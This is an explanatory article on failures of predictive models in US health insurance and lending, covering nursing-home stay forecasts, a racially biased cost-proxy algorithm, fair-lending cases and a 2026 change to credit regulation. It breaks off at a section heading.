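# Safety failures of deployed AI in health insurance and financial services

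## How insurers and lenders use AI to make decisions

Health insurers, banks and other lenders use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whose treatment to pay for, whom to lend to and which payments to stop as suspected fraud. They also use it to answer customers. Most of this work is prediction. *It's still not magic*, a 2026 report by Patel for the London Foundation for Banking & Finance, describes finance as built around guesses about who will repay, what to insure and which transactions look suspicious. Health insurers also make predictions, such as how long a patient will need care or whether a bill is fraudulent. A large part of AI's appeal is that it can make millions of these predictions at low cost. According to KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, executives at nearly every major US health insurer told Wall Street analysts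 in 2026 that using AI in coverage decisions would help save money.

### Prior authorization and Medicare Advantage

Many of the best-documented disputes involve Medicare Advantage, which is part of Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Members can stay in traditional Medicare, which the government runs, or choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the benefits. The government pays that insurer a set amount per member, so each day of care the insurer declines to cover lowers its costs.

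Insurers control spending partly through prior authorization, which requires a doctor or hospital to get the insurer's approval before a treatment if the insurer is to pay for it. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the US health research organisation KFF, also describes two later checks. In concurrent review, the insurer decides during the patient's care whether to keep paying. Retrospective review takes place after the care has ended. All three matter for post-acute care, which is nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay, often in a skilled nursing facility (a nursing home with medical staff). An insurer can approve such a stay and stop paying for it two weeks later.

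### One request and one application

Insurers and lenders handle very different requests through the same process. A hospital might ask an insurer to pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility for an 82-year-old woman in a Medicare Advantage plan who has had surgery for a broken hip. A 35-year-old man might apply online for a loan to replace his car.

The insurer starts with the hospital's notes, the woman's age and diagnosis, and her past claims. The lender starts with the application form and a credit report that lists the man's debts and missed payments. Missing information can matter just as much. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) point out that medical records often contain nothing about a patient's social support, even though how soon she can leave depends directly on whether anyone at home can help her up the stairs.

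A model then scores the file using what it has learned from past cases with known outcomes. For the man, the score is a probability that he will fail to repay. For the woman, it may be an expected number of days in the facility, which is what nH Predict, the best-known model of this kind, forecasts. Someone at the firm has to choose the cut-offs that tie scores to actions. A lender might approve everyone below a 5% risk of default, refuse everyone above 12% and send the rest to a loan officer. An insurer might immediately approve requests that look like the ones it always grants and pass the others to a nurse or doctor. Or it might stop paying once the predicted number of days has passed. These two approaches would have very different consequences for the patient, even though the model could be identical.

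A person may then review the decision. According to KFF, federal rules from 2023 bar Medicare Advantage insurers from deciding medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and require a health care professional to review any denial based on medical necessity. US law has no general rule requiring a person to review a lender's model's decision to refuse an applicant.

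The firm then has to tell the person its decision. A health insurer that denies a request sends a letter with its reasons and instructions for appealing. A US lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice stating its reasons. If the notice cites a short credit history, that helps the applicant only if the short history did lower the score, and with a complicated model even the lender may find this hard to establish.

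The last step is the appeal. The woman can appeal to her insurer and, if that fails, to outside reviewers. The man has no comparable right, but he can dispute a mistake in his credit report, ask the lender to reconsider, or apply to another lender. Few patients appeal. KFF found that patients and providers appealed only 11.7% of Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials in 2023, and that 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part (cited in Carroll, 2025).

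Insurers reversed a little under 10% of all denials, which is the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate. The overturn rate doesn't show that four in five denials were wrong, because people probably appeal the cases they expect to win. The figures also don't show whether the 88% of denials that nobody appealed were correct.

### Rules, trained models and language models

Three kinds of software do this work, often inside a single product, and people tend to call all of them AI.

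A fixed rule is a set of steps written in advance, such as rejecting a claim if the treatment code is not on the approved list for the diagnosis. Insurers have used such decision trees for years. They always give the same answer to the same input, and anyone with access can read the rule to see why. They go wrong when the rule is bad or when a firm applies it to a question that needs individual judgment.

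To build a statistical model, a programmer supplies past records with known outcomes instead of writing the steps, and a training procedure finds the weights that best reproduce those outcomes. The method may be a simple regression or a large neural network. Such a model can go wrong even if its code has no errors, because the records were unrepresentative, the world has changed since, or past decisions were unfair. Mello and colleagues warn that a tool trained on an insurer's old denials may treat them as correct answers and so entrench them.

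A language model is also trained on data, but its output is text. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* describes generative AI, which includes language models, as a predictive algorithm that guesses what should come next in a sequence. Insurers use these systems to extract facts from medical records, summarise them for reviewers and draft letters, and banks use them to answer customers. The systems typically fail by producing fluent but false statements.

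It is not always clear what counts as AI. For example, a lender may fit a regression to past loans, then turn the result into a fixed table that adds points for a steady job and subtracts them for a missed payment. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators work together, had to choose a definition when it surveyed health insurers. Its report, *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, counts generalized linear models, a common type of regression, as machine learning but excludes scorecards and point tables. A fixed table of points would therefore fall outside the survey even if it came from a model that the survey counts as machine learning.

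Whether a fixed rule or a trained model made a decision affects what investigators should look for when something goes wrong. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk, without checking medical necessity in each case. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI. If a fixed rule denied the claims, there was no training data to check for bias, and the remedy was to change the rule or stop using it that way. If a trained model denied them, investigators needed to know what it had learned and from which records. Calling every automated denial an "AI failure" also makes the alternatives seem more reliable than they are. Mello and colleagues cite evidence that human reviewers and non-AI algorithms also make many erroneous decisions.

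The opposite mistake is to exempt a model from scrutiny because a person signs the final decision. The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, suggested that regulators exclude algorithms that do not decide autonomously from a new tool for examining insurers' AI. The regulators declined because such systems still influence decisions, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). That seems right, since in the woman's case a forecast of 14 days could shape everything that follows, even if a person signs the letter.

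### Errors and safety failures

Any system that sorts cases makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a case it flags by mistake, and a false negative is a case it should have flagged but missed. Who is harmed by each error depends on what the system is looking for. If a lender's model looks for people who will default, a false positive is a reliable borrower who gets no loan, and a false negative is a loan that goes bad. If an insurer's model looks for unnecessary care, a false positive is a patient who loses care they needed.

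Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. A stricter lender has fewer defaults but turns away more people who would have repaid. Only a better model or better data can reduce both errors at once, so when a firm sets the threshold, it is choosing who should bear the mistakes.

The firm also detects one kind of error far more often than the other. A lender learns about its false negatives when borrowers stop paying, but it almost never learns about its false positives, because someone it refused has no loan with it to repay. Insurers likewise rarely learn that a denial was wrong when the patient accepts it. Errors against customers can therefore accumulate without appearing in the firm's own data, which supports the advice of Mello and colleagues that insurers apply the highest scrutiny to tools that could wrongly mark a request as not approvable.

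The share of flags that are false alarms also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing being looked for is among all the cases examined. Fraud is so rare among card payments that a system that wrongly flags only a tiny share of honest payments can still raise more false alarms than true ones. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because software that never flagged anything would be right nearly every time.

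For systems like these, a safety failure is harm that a system in live use causes to people or to the firm. This includes harm from an accurate model that a firm puts to a bad use, as well as the firm's own losses, such as those from undetected fraud or fines. It excludes a model that performs badly in trials and never reaches a customer.

Insurers' and lenders' decisions can harm people when they are wrong, late, unequal or unexplained. A wrong decision may refuse care that the plan should cover or grant a loan to someone who cannot repay it. A correct decision can still harm a patient if approval arrives after her family has given up and taken her home. Carroll cites a KFF survey in which 26% of patients with denied claims reported significant delays in treatment and 24% reported a decline in health, though these figures cover denied claims in general, not just those involving AI. Unequal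 decisions are harder to spot because each one can look defensible on its own, and the pattern emerges only when somebody compares groups. Without an explanation, people cannot tell whether any of this has happened to them. According to Mello and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI.

### How many firms use it

DeFrain and colleagues report that 78 of the 93 companies (84%) in US state regulators' latest survey of health insurers were using AI. Sixteen states surveyed the companies, most of them large, between October 2024 and January 2025. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) gives a figure of 92% from the same survey because it also counts companies that were planning to use AI or exploring it. The survey is nearly two years old, so its figures are probably low by now.

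Live use in prior authorization was less common than the headline suggests:

| AI task, among 76 insurers selling individual plans | Using, planning or exploring | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a treatment needs prior authorization | 26 (34%) | 7 |
| Reviewing requests for approval | 52 (68%) | 29 |
| Reviewing requests for denial | 9 (12%) | 4 |

DeFrain and colleagues report in their executive summary that 12% of companies (nine) use AI to deny requests, but fewer than half of those nine had a live system. The survey results are also not entirely consistent. In response to a separate question about prior authorization across all plans, only 18 companies reported having AI in production. Mello and colleagues cite a figure of 37% from the survey, but this appears to include the 16 companies that expected to start within a year.

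The regulators also asked what share of each company's AI models ran with no human intervention. Of 84 companies, 54 answered none, 21 answered 5%, and two answered 75%. These figures don't show what share of decisions were automated, because one automated model can handle more cases than twenty others combined. A bigger limitation is that the survey covered individual, employer and student plans but not Medicare Advantage, where the nursing-home disputes arose.

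The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms worldwide between October 2025 and January 2026 for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). It found that 81% were adopting AI at some level and 40% were at an advanced stage. Customer support was the most common use that customers deal with directly, with 74% of firms at least piloting it, compared with 57% for fraud detection and 54% for modelling credit risk. About half (52%) were piloting or using AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as producing scores or text.

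The two surveys are hard to compare. State regulators legally required insurers to answer, whereas the Cambridge firms volunteered, and firms keen on AI were more likely to volunteer. More than a third of the Cambridge firms had 50 or fewer employees, and the survey counts a pilot at a small payments company the same as a credit model at a national bank.

### Allegations, findings and settlements

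Much of what the public knows about failures of these systems comes from lawsuits and investigations, whose documents differ in what they establish. A complaint contains allegations that the plaintiff's lawyers wrote to win the case and that nobody has yet tested. Even when a judge refuses to dismiss a case early on, the judge is generally assuming that the alleged facts are true and deciding whether they would break the law, so the ruling does not show whether the claims about the algorithm are true. In May 2026, KFF described the class actions over insurers' algorithms as still moving through the courts.

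A regulator's finding is stronger evidence, because the agency can usually demand documents and the firm gets a chance to respond. But many investigations end in a settlement, in which the firm pays or promises to change, often without admitting anything. The Labor Department's case over bulk denials ended with a fund to compensate patients for improperly denied claims, but a settlement does not establish how the software worked.

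The best evidence is a court's judgment after a trial or a firm's own admission. Admissions tend to be narrow, but a firm has little reason to invent a fault in its own system. Independent audits and academic studies are nearly as strong when the researchers had access to the firm's data, and they often explain the cause better than any court. Press investigations are as strong as the internal documents and witnesses behind them. Company surveys are weaker because firms are describing themselves. The insurers in the state survey had less reason than usual to shade their answers because the sixteen states had agreed not to use the responses to judge a company's compliance with the law.

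## Models that predict the wrong thing or treat groups unequally

A model can learn to predict only what its builders have data on, and they often lack data on what they care about. Insurers record how much each patient cost, but not how much a patient would benefit from a nurse's regular attention. So the builders train the model to predict cost and assume that the expensive patients are the ones who need help. Cost is then a proxy target, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

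A proxy does the most damage when it reflects the real goal less accurately for some groups than for others. Ordinary accuracy tests compare the model's predictions with the proxy, so they won't reveal this problem, and a model that passes them all can still direct help to the wrong patients.

### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems and insurers used to pick patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year.

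The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get. Their data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs, procedures and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the next year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked the family doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

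Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the score was not an accurate measure of need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed worse diabetes, blood pressure and anaemia in Black patients at the same score, so the gap was not just a result of how doctors record diagnoses.

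The researchers then compared costs in the same way. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. The algorithm predicted its target, cost, about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked it against spending would have found almost nothing wrong.

Both results can be true because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as poor transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases, but they can't separate these causes with their data. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists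 and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they often received care late.

### What changing the target did

The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly replaced the healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The figure is a good measure of the gap, but it doesn't reliably predict what a practical fix would achieve.

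A second experiment comes closer to that. The researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the target, and looked at the 3% of patients each one ranked highest.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
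| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, but the illness model was noticeably worse at finding the patients who would cost the most. Whether that is a drawback depends on the programme's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that care management works mainly by preventing health crises, and that it increases some other kinds of spending, such as primary care. On that view, total cost was a doubtful target even for a hospital that only wanted to save money.

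The doctors who made many of the enrolment decisions did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores. The study describes this as doctors correcting a small part of the bias, but by its own test the difference could easily be due to chance.

After the researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, the company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the prediction target to a combination of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was an early result from a joint project, and the paper describes building the improvement into a later version only as a hope.

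Researchers have since used the case to develop better checks. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests AEquity, a method meant to detect a biased target from a small sample (1,024 patients) before anyone builds the full model. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines the same problem but focuses on the model's inputs, which matter because a model that predicts a flawed target more accurately can be a worse model. If people who live far from a hospital are sicker but spend less, for example, adding distance to the model would improve its forecast of cost and push those patients further down the list.

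The 2019 findings describe an algorithm as it was more than a decade ago, and they are not evidence about what any insurer uses today. The mechanism is still worth checking for in any model trained on spending or an insurer's past decisions.

### How to measure a gap in lending

Lending models usually predict something closer to what the lender cares about, which is whether the borrower repays. The problem is more often in the inputs, because a seemingly neutral fact about an applicant can correlate with race or sex. Policyholders have alleged a similar problem with insurers' fraud flags.

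US law has traditionally recognised two kinds of discrimination in credit. Disparate treatment is deliberate, and includes putting race or a close stand-in for it into a model. Disparate impact occurs when a rule or model that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group, even if unintentionally. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a law firm's report on an online lending platform, sets out the usual three-step test for disparate impact: whether the model disproportionately disadvantages a protected group; if so, whether it serves a legitimate business need; and if it does, whether a less discriminatory alternative would still meet that need.

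For approvals, the usual measure at the first step is the adverse impact ratio, the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.67. Under a common rule of thumb borrowed from US employment regulators, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Relman Colfax set a stricter threshold of 0.9 and also required that the gap be too large to attribute to chance.

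When nearly everyone gets a loan, the ratio can hide large differences in how often groups are refused. A lender that approves 90% of one group and 99% of another has a ratio of 0.91 and passes both thresholds, although it refuses the first group ten times as often. The ratio also doesn't account for differences in applicants' finances, so a low figure is a reason to investigate, not proof that anyone broke the law.

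### Earnest and the college default rate

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the state of Massachusetts. The settlement, the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, centres on the Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education figure for the average rate of loan defaults associated with a particular college. Until September 2017, Earnest used this figure to score people who wanted to refinance their student loans. An applicant with a good job and a clean record could lose points because other people from the same college had failed to repay.

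The Attorney General alleged that, as a result, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms. The settlement includes no approval rates, so outsiders can't calculate an adverse impact ratio or judge how large the effect was.

The state also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact or examined how particular inputs affected the scores. Company policy required written certification that each new lending criterion met its fair lending rules, but according to the Attorney General, the compliance officer never received one. The state separately alleged that until June 2023, Earnest had a fixed rule that automatically rejected non-citizens without a green card before considering whether they could repay.

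Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking any law. The settlement is not an admission, but it bars Earnest from using the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in its models. Metrey (2025), in *No AI Law?*, an analysis for the law firm Hudson Cook, interprets the state as objecting to the lack of testing, not to the use of the default rate itself. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the settlement, in which the state alleges that Earnest broke the law each time it used the variable.

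The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) presents the case as one about AI, which is a loose description of Earnest's original refinancing model. That model was a scorecard with variables and weights that people had picked because they expected them to predict default, so it was closer to a fixed rule than to a trained model. The state said Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. If so, the later model's target was Earnest's past decisions rather than whether borrowers repaid, which carries the same risk as training an insurer's tool on old denials.

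### The Apple Card inquiry

An alarming story about a credit model can also have an ordinary explanation. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, had offered him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar experience. Many people concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women.

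The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated, and its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state using regression, a statistical method that can compare men and women whose other recorded characteristics are the same. It found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or through disparate impact. The bank could also explain its decision about each person who had complained to the department. Couples who shared their money often had quite different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

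This is strong evidence, but the regulator published no approval rates or credit limits by sex, so nobody else can check the analysis. Comparing similar applicants is also a narrower test than calculating an adverse impact ratio. If women tend to have thinner credit records because the mortgage is in the husband's name, they may get lower limits on average even though a regression that accounts for credit records shows no gap. The regulator itself warned that lawful credit scoring "can reflect and perpetuate societal inequality".

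Relman Colfax left creditworthiness out of its first comparison because it reasoned that even a legitimate criterion might have a less discriminatory substitute. If the New York regulator had done the same, it might have reported a gap between men and women without finding discrimination.

### Why fairness measures conflict

One way to check a score for bias is to test whether it is calibrated by group, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome in each group. In symbols, E[Y | R, group A] = E[Y | R, group B], where R is the score, Y is the outcome and E is the average. If a lender's score is calibrated by group for default, about 50 of every 1,000 people given a 5% risk should default in each group. A lender can only check this for the people it lent to. The result also depends on which outcome is used as Y. The health algorithm was close to calibrated by race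 for cost but badly miscalibrated for illness.

Other measures compare a model's decisions across groups, and *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* defines two common ones. Demographic parity requires the model to select the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires equal rates of true positives and false positives across groups, which in lending means that reliable borrowers face the same chance of a wrongful refusal whatever their group.

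These all sound reasonable, but a model usually can't satisfy them together. Suppose a lender puts applicants into two classes, one with a 5% risk of default and one with a 20% risk, and the score is perfectly calibrated in both groups. It approves the lower-risk class and refuses the other. There are 1,000 applicants in each group, but more of group B fall into the riskier class:

| | Group A | Group B |
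|---|---|---|
| 5% risk, approved | 800 | 500 |
| 20% risk, refused | 200 | 500 |
| Would have repaid | 920 | 875 |
| Would have repaid but refused | 160 (17%) | 400 (46%) |

The score estimates risk accurately for everyone, but the adverse impact ratio is 50/80, or 0.63, and a reliable borrower in group B is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in group A. The lender could even out the refusals by applying a stricter cut-off to group A, but then people with the same risk would get different decisions because of their group, which is disparate treatment if the groups are racial.

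The conflict appears whenever the groups default at different rates and the model predicts imperfectly, even if the arithmetic is right and the programmer is unbiased. In practice, both conditions are nearly always met. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and chose calibration for illness because the programme was meant to help the sickest patients. A lender has no such obvious answer, but it can look for a better model. With one that separates reliable borrowers in group B from risky ones, the lender could reduce the 400 without lending to more people who default.

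### Upstart and the search for a less unequal model

The most detailed public account of such a search concerns Upstart, a platform that uses machine learning to approve and price loans for banks. Its model considers applicants' education as well as their finances. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that this could disadvantage people who attended historically Black colleges. Upstart agreed to let Relman Colfax examine the model and publish its findings.

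Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average entrance test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group, so that these colleges counted the same, on average, as the rest. If graduates of one of these colleges earned 10% more than the average for colleges of that type, the model treated the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. As far as the settlement shows, Earnest made no such correction to the default rate it used.

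Relman Colfax found no sign that any single input was a close proxy for race, sex or age. It couldn't rule out that inputs acted as proxies in combination, because its method didn't test the combinations that a machine learning model forms internally. Approval rates for Black applicants were low enough to fall below its 0.9 cutoff, first in early 2021 and again in data up to early 2022. The firm also reported differences in interest rates, but none large enough to cross its threshold. It stressed that such gaps are common in credit models and don't on their own show a violation.

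Relman Colfax then looked for an alternative model. Testers do this by building many versions of the model, with different settings and combinations of inputs, and checking whether any narrows the gap while predicting about as well. None uses race as an input, though the testers need estimates of applicants' race to measure the gap. Relman Colfax also rejected versions that would create new gaps for another group. It found one version that would probably have qualified, but Upstart had updated its model before the firm finished its analysis.

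The two sides then reached an impasse over what "about as well" means, which Relman Colfax describes in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). If, for example, the current model scored 80 on some measure of accuracy, give or take 2 points, and an alternative scored 79, Relman Colfax would consider the alternative good enough because 79 is within the range in which the current model might really perform. Upstart preferred to compare the two models directly. Both are run on the same applicants, so a lucky or unlucky sample affects them in much the same way. The 1-point gap may therefore be accurate to within a fraction of a point, and the alternative would count as worse.

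Upstart has the better method for establishing whether one model is less accurate than another, but that doesn't establish whether the difference matters. Relman Colfax points out that some lenders decide in advance how much performance they will give up for a less discriminatory model. It adds that a lender may struggle to call a drop in performance unacceptable if it treats an equal drop as unimportant when validating or monitoring its models. Upstart replies that its business depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. The evidence on practical effects was mixed. The less discriminatory alternative predicted default almost exactly as well as the existing model, but Upstart also needs to predict who will repay early, which changes how much a loan earns.

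Relman Colfax conceded that a court might side with Upstart. But it worried that if an alternative model has to match the original exactly on the chosen measure, lenders will rarely adopt one, because they have already tuned the original to do as well as possible on that measure. Upstart accepted nearly all of the firm's other recommendations, including the 0.9 threshold. It also developed its own technique, in which a second model detects disparities and feeds them back to the first, but planned to use it to reduce approval gaps only when the ratio fell below 0.8. Relman Colfax did not validate that technique.

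### Giving people the real reason

An applicant who suspects unfair treatment has little evidence except the adverse action notice. A lender that scores applicants with a table of points can write this notice easily by listing the items on which the applicant lost the most points.

Identifying the reason for a refusal is much harder when the effect of one input depends on the others. Suppose neither a short credit history nor a high card balance lowers an applicant's score by itself, but together they lower it by 40 points and lead to a refusal. One method attributes 20 points to each. Another removes one factor at a time, and removing either restores all 40 points. The result also depends on whether the applicant is compared with, for example, the average applicant or one who was barely approved. These are all defensible descriptions of the same calculation, but they can lead a lender to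 state different reasons in the refusal letter.

Many faulty notices have simpler causes. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, Earnest's staff had to choose the reasons for refusing a loan from a drop-down menu that at various times left out educational factors, including the Cohort Default Rate, even though the models used them. When the true reason was missing, staff picked another. Earnest later introduced a model to generate the reasons automatically. When that model failed to give a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the first model had refused the loan without being able to see how it had reached its result. The settlement requires Earnest to use interpretable models for credit decisions and to have a way to check every reason on every notice.

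The Apple Card complaints exposed a gap in federal law, which entitles people to reasons when a lender turns them down but not when it approves them with a disappointing credit limit. The entrepreneur complained that customer service could not explain the difference between the two limits, although the bank later explained its decisions on other complaints to New York's regulator. The regulator criticised this lack of transparency and a rule that made customers wait six months before they could appeal their limit. The bank dropped the rule soon after the complaints became public.

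### Disparate impact in US credit law in 2026

The federal rules on unequal outcomes changed while these arguments were still going on. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the main statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On 22 April 2026 it published a final rule removing disparate impact from the regulation, effective 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a law firm's summary, says this is the first time the agency has taken the position that the Act doesn't authorise disparate impact claims. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes the rule as one of several moves by the Trump administration to cut back fair lending enforcement.

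The CFPB bases its case on the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the agency reads that phrase as not referring to the effects of an action. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under some discrimination laws, including the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* reports the CFPB's point that the Court has not extended them to all such laws. There is also a practical argument that a lender that can be liable for a statistical gap may feel pressure to adjust its model with race in mind, and so move towards the deliberate discrimination that the law also forbids.

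Consumer advocates see the rule as removing the most important part of the law. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* says that the rule guts the agency's fair lending enforcement. Their argument is especially strong for predictive models. The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined did not use race, and nothing suggests that its makers meant to disadvantage anyone. A credit model with the same kind of fault would be very hard to challenge under a law that prohibited only intentional discrimination.

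A court could still decide that the Act covers disparate impact, contrary to the CFPB's reading. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's view of an ambiguous statute.

The ban on disparate treatment remains, and the new federal rule's main changes do not affect the duty to give reasons for refusing credit. The Fair Housing Act still applies to home loans. States can also act under their own laws, as Massachusetts did with Earnest. Its Attorney General alleged that using the Cohort Default Rate violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and was an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection law. The new rule weakens only the federal claim.

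## An algorithm that predicts nursing-home stays, and the denials that followed

An accurate model can still do harm if a firm misuses its predictions. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns nH Predict, software that forecasts how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth, one of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, used the forecasts to decide when to stop paying. UnitedHealth denies this, and no court has yet ruled on it. Federal investigators have published high figures for denials of nursing care, but the most recent figures cover a type of decision for which UnitedHealth says it no longer uses the tool.

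### What the tool produces and who uses it

nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care for UnitedHealth and other Medicare Advantage insurers. It began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. Much of what outsiders know about the tool comes from UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which the company's lawyers filed in February 2026 to limit the documents it had to hand over. The lawyers had every reason to describe the tool favourably, but they backed the description with written declarations to the court, and parts of it help the other side.

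According to the filing, nH Predict estimates how many days a patient will spend in the facility, how intensive her therapy will be, how much her ability to function may improve, whether she may need to go back to hospital, and how much caregiver help she will need afterwards. It also shows where similar patients went when they left. These estimates go to the facility, the patient and her family, and naviHealth's care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists or other licensed professionals.

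The model's data come only from past stays in skilled nursing facilities. The filing does not list the patient information the model uses, though UnitedHealth told the court it had already given the plaintiffs documents explaining the inputs.

naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators. Some 460 of them handle prior authorization and 1,500 handle concurrent review during the stay. A coordinator can approve care but cannot deny it. When a coordinator can't establish that the care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all of them licensed physicians.

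Suppose nH Predict forecasts a stay of 14 days for the 82-year-old woman recovering from hip surgery. The coordinator can use the forecast to arrange home care or order safety equipment before the woman leaves, and also uses it to help set the date of the next review. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's notes and either authorises more days or refers the case to a medical director. If the medical director decides that coverage should end, the facility gives the woman a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. She gets a detailed explanation only if she appeals.

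UnitedHealth says that coordinators set review dates using their clinical judgment, and that Medicare requires regular assessments of these patients, the first by the eighth day. But it acknowledges that the algorithm's forecast can affect when someone reviews whether a patient still needs to be in the nursing home.

### How a forecast can become a limit

Medicare covers her stay if, among other things, she needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient in such a facility. The average stay for similar patients can't be used to determine whether she meets those conditions. Suppose ten patients like her need 7, 9, 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 17, 20 and 23 days. A forecast of 14 days would correctly predict their average, but an insurer that stopped paying for everyone after day 14 would deny four of them a total of 19 days of care they needed.

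The forecast could also be too low. Past stays don't always reflect how long patients needed care, because some ended when an insurer stopped paying. If many did, the model will predict shorter stays, and once insurers act on its predictions, later records will contain even more short stays. No public evidence shows whether this happened with nH Predict.

The most serious claim about the tool's use came from the health news site STAT, which reported in November 2023 that naviHealth had set staff a target that year of keeping stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. For a 14-day stay, 1% is just over three hours, so the target makes more sense for an average across many patients than for each one.

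The effect of such a target would depend on how accurate the forecasts were. Suppose a coordinator has ten patients whose forecasts add up to 140 days. If the patients do need 140 days, the coordinator meets the target without intervening. If the model underestimates their frailty and they need 160, the coordinator can meet it only by cutting nearly 19 days from their combined stays. Coordinators can't deny care, but they can schedule a review early or refer a borderline case they might otherwise have approved.

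No court has tested STAT's report, but two senators have raised a broader concern that is consistent with it. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that the subcommittee had documented ways in which insurers' employees may have been under pressure to follow a machine's recommendations.

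### UnitedHealth's defence

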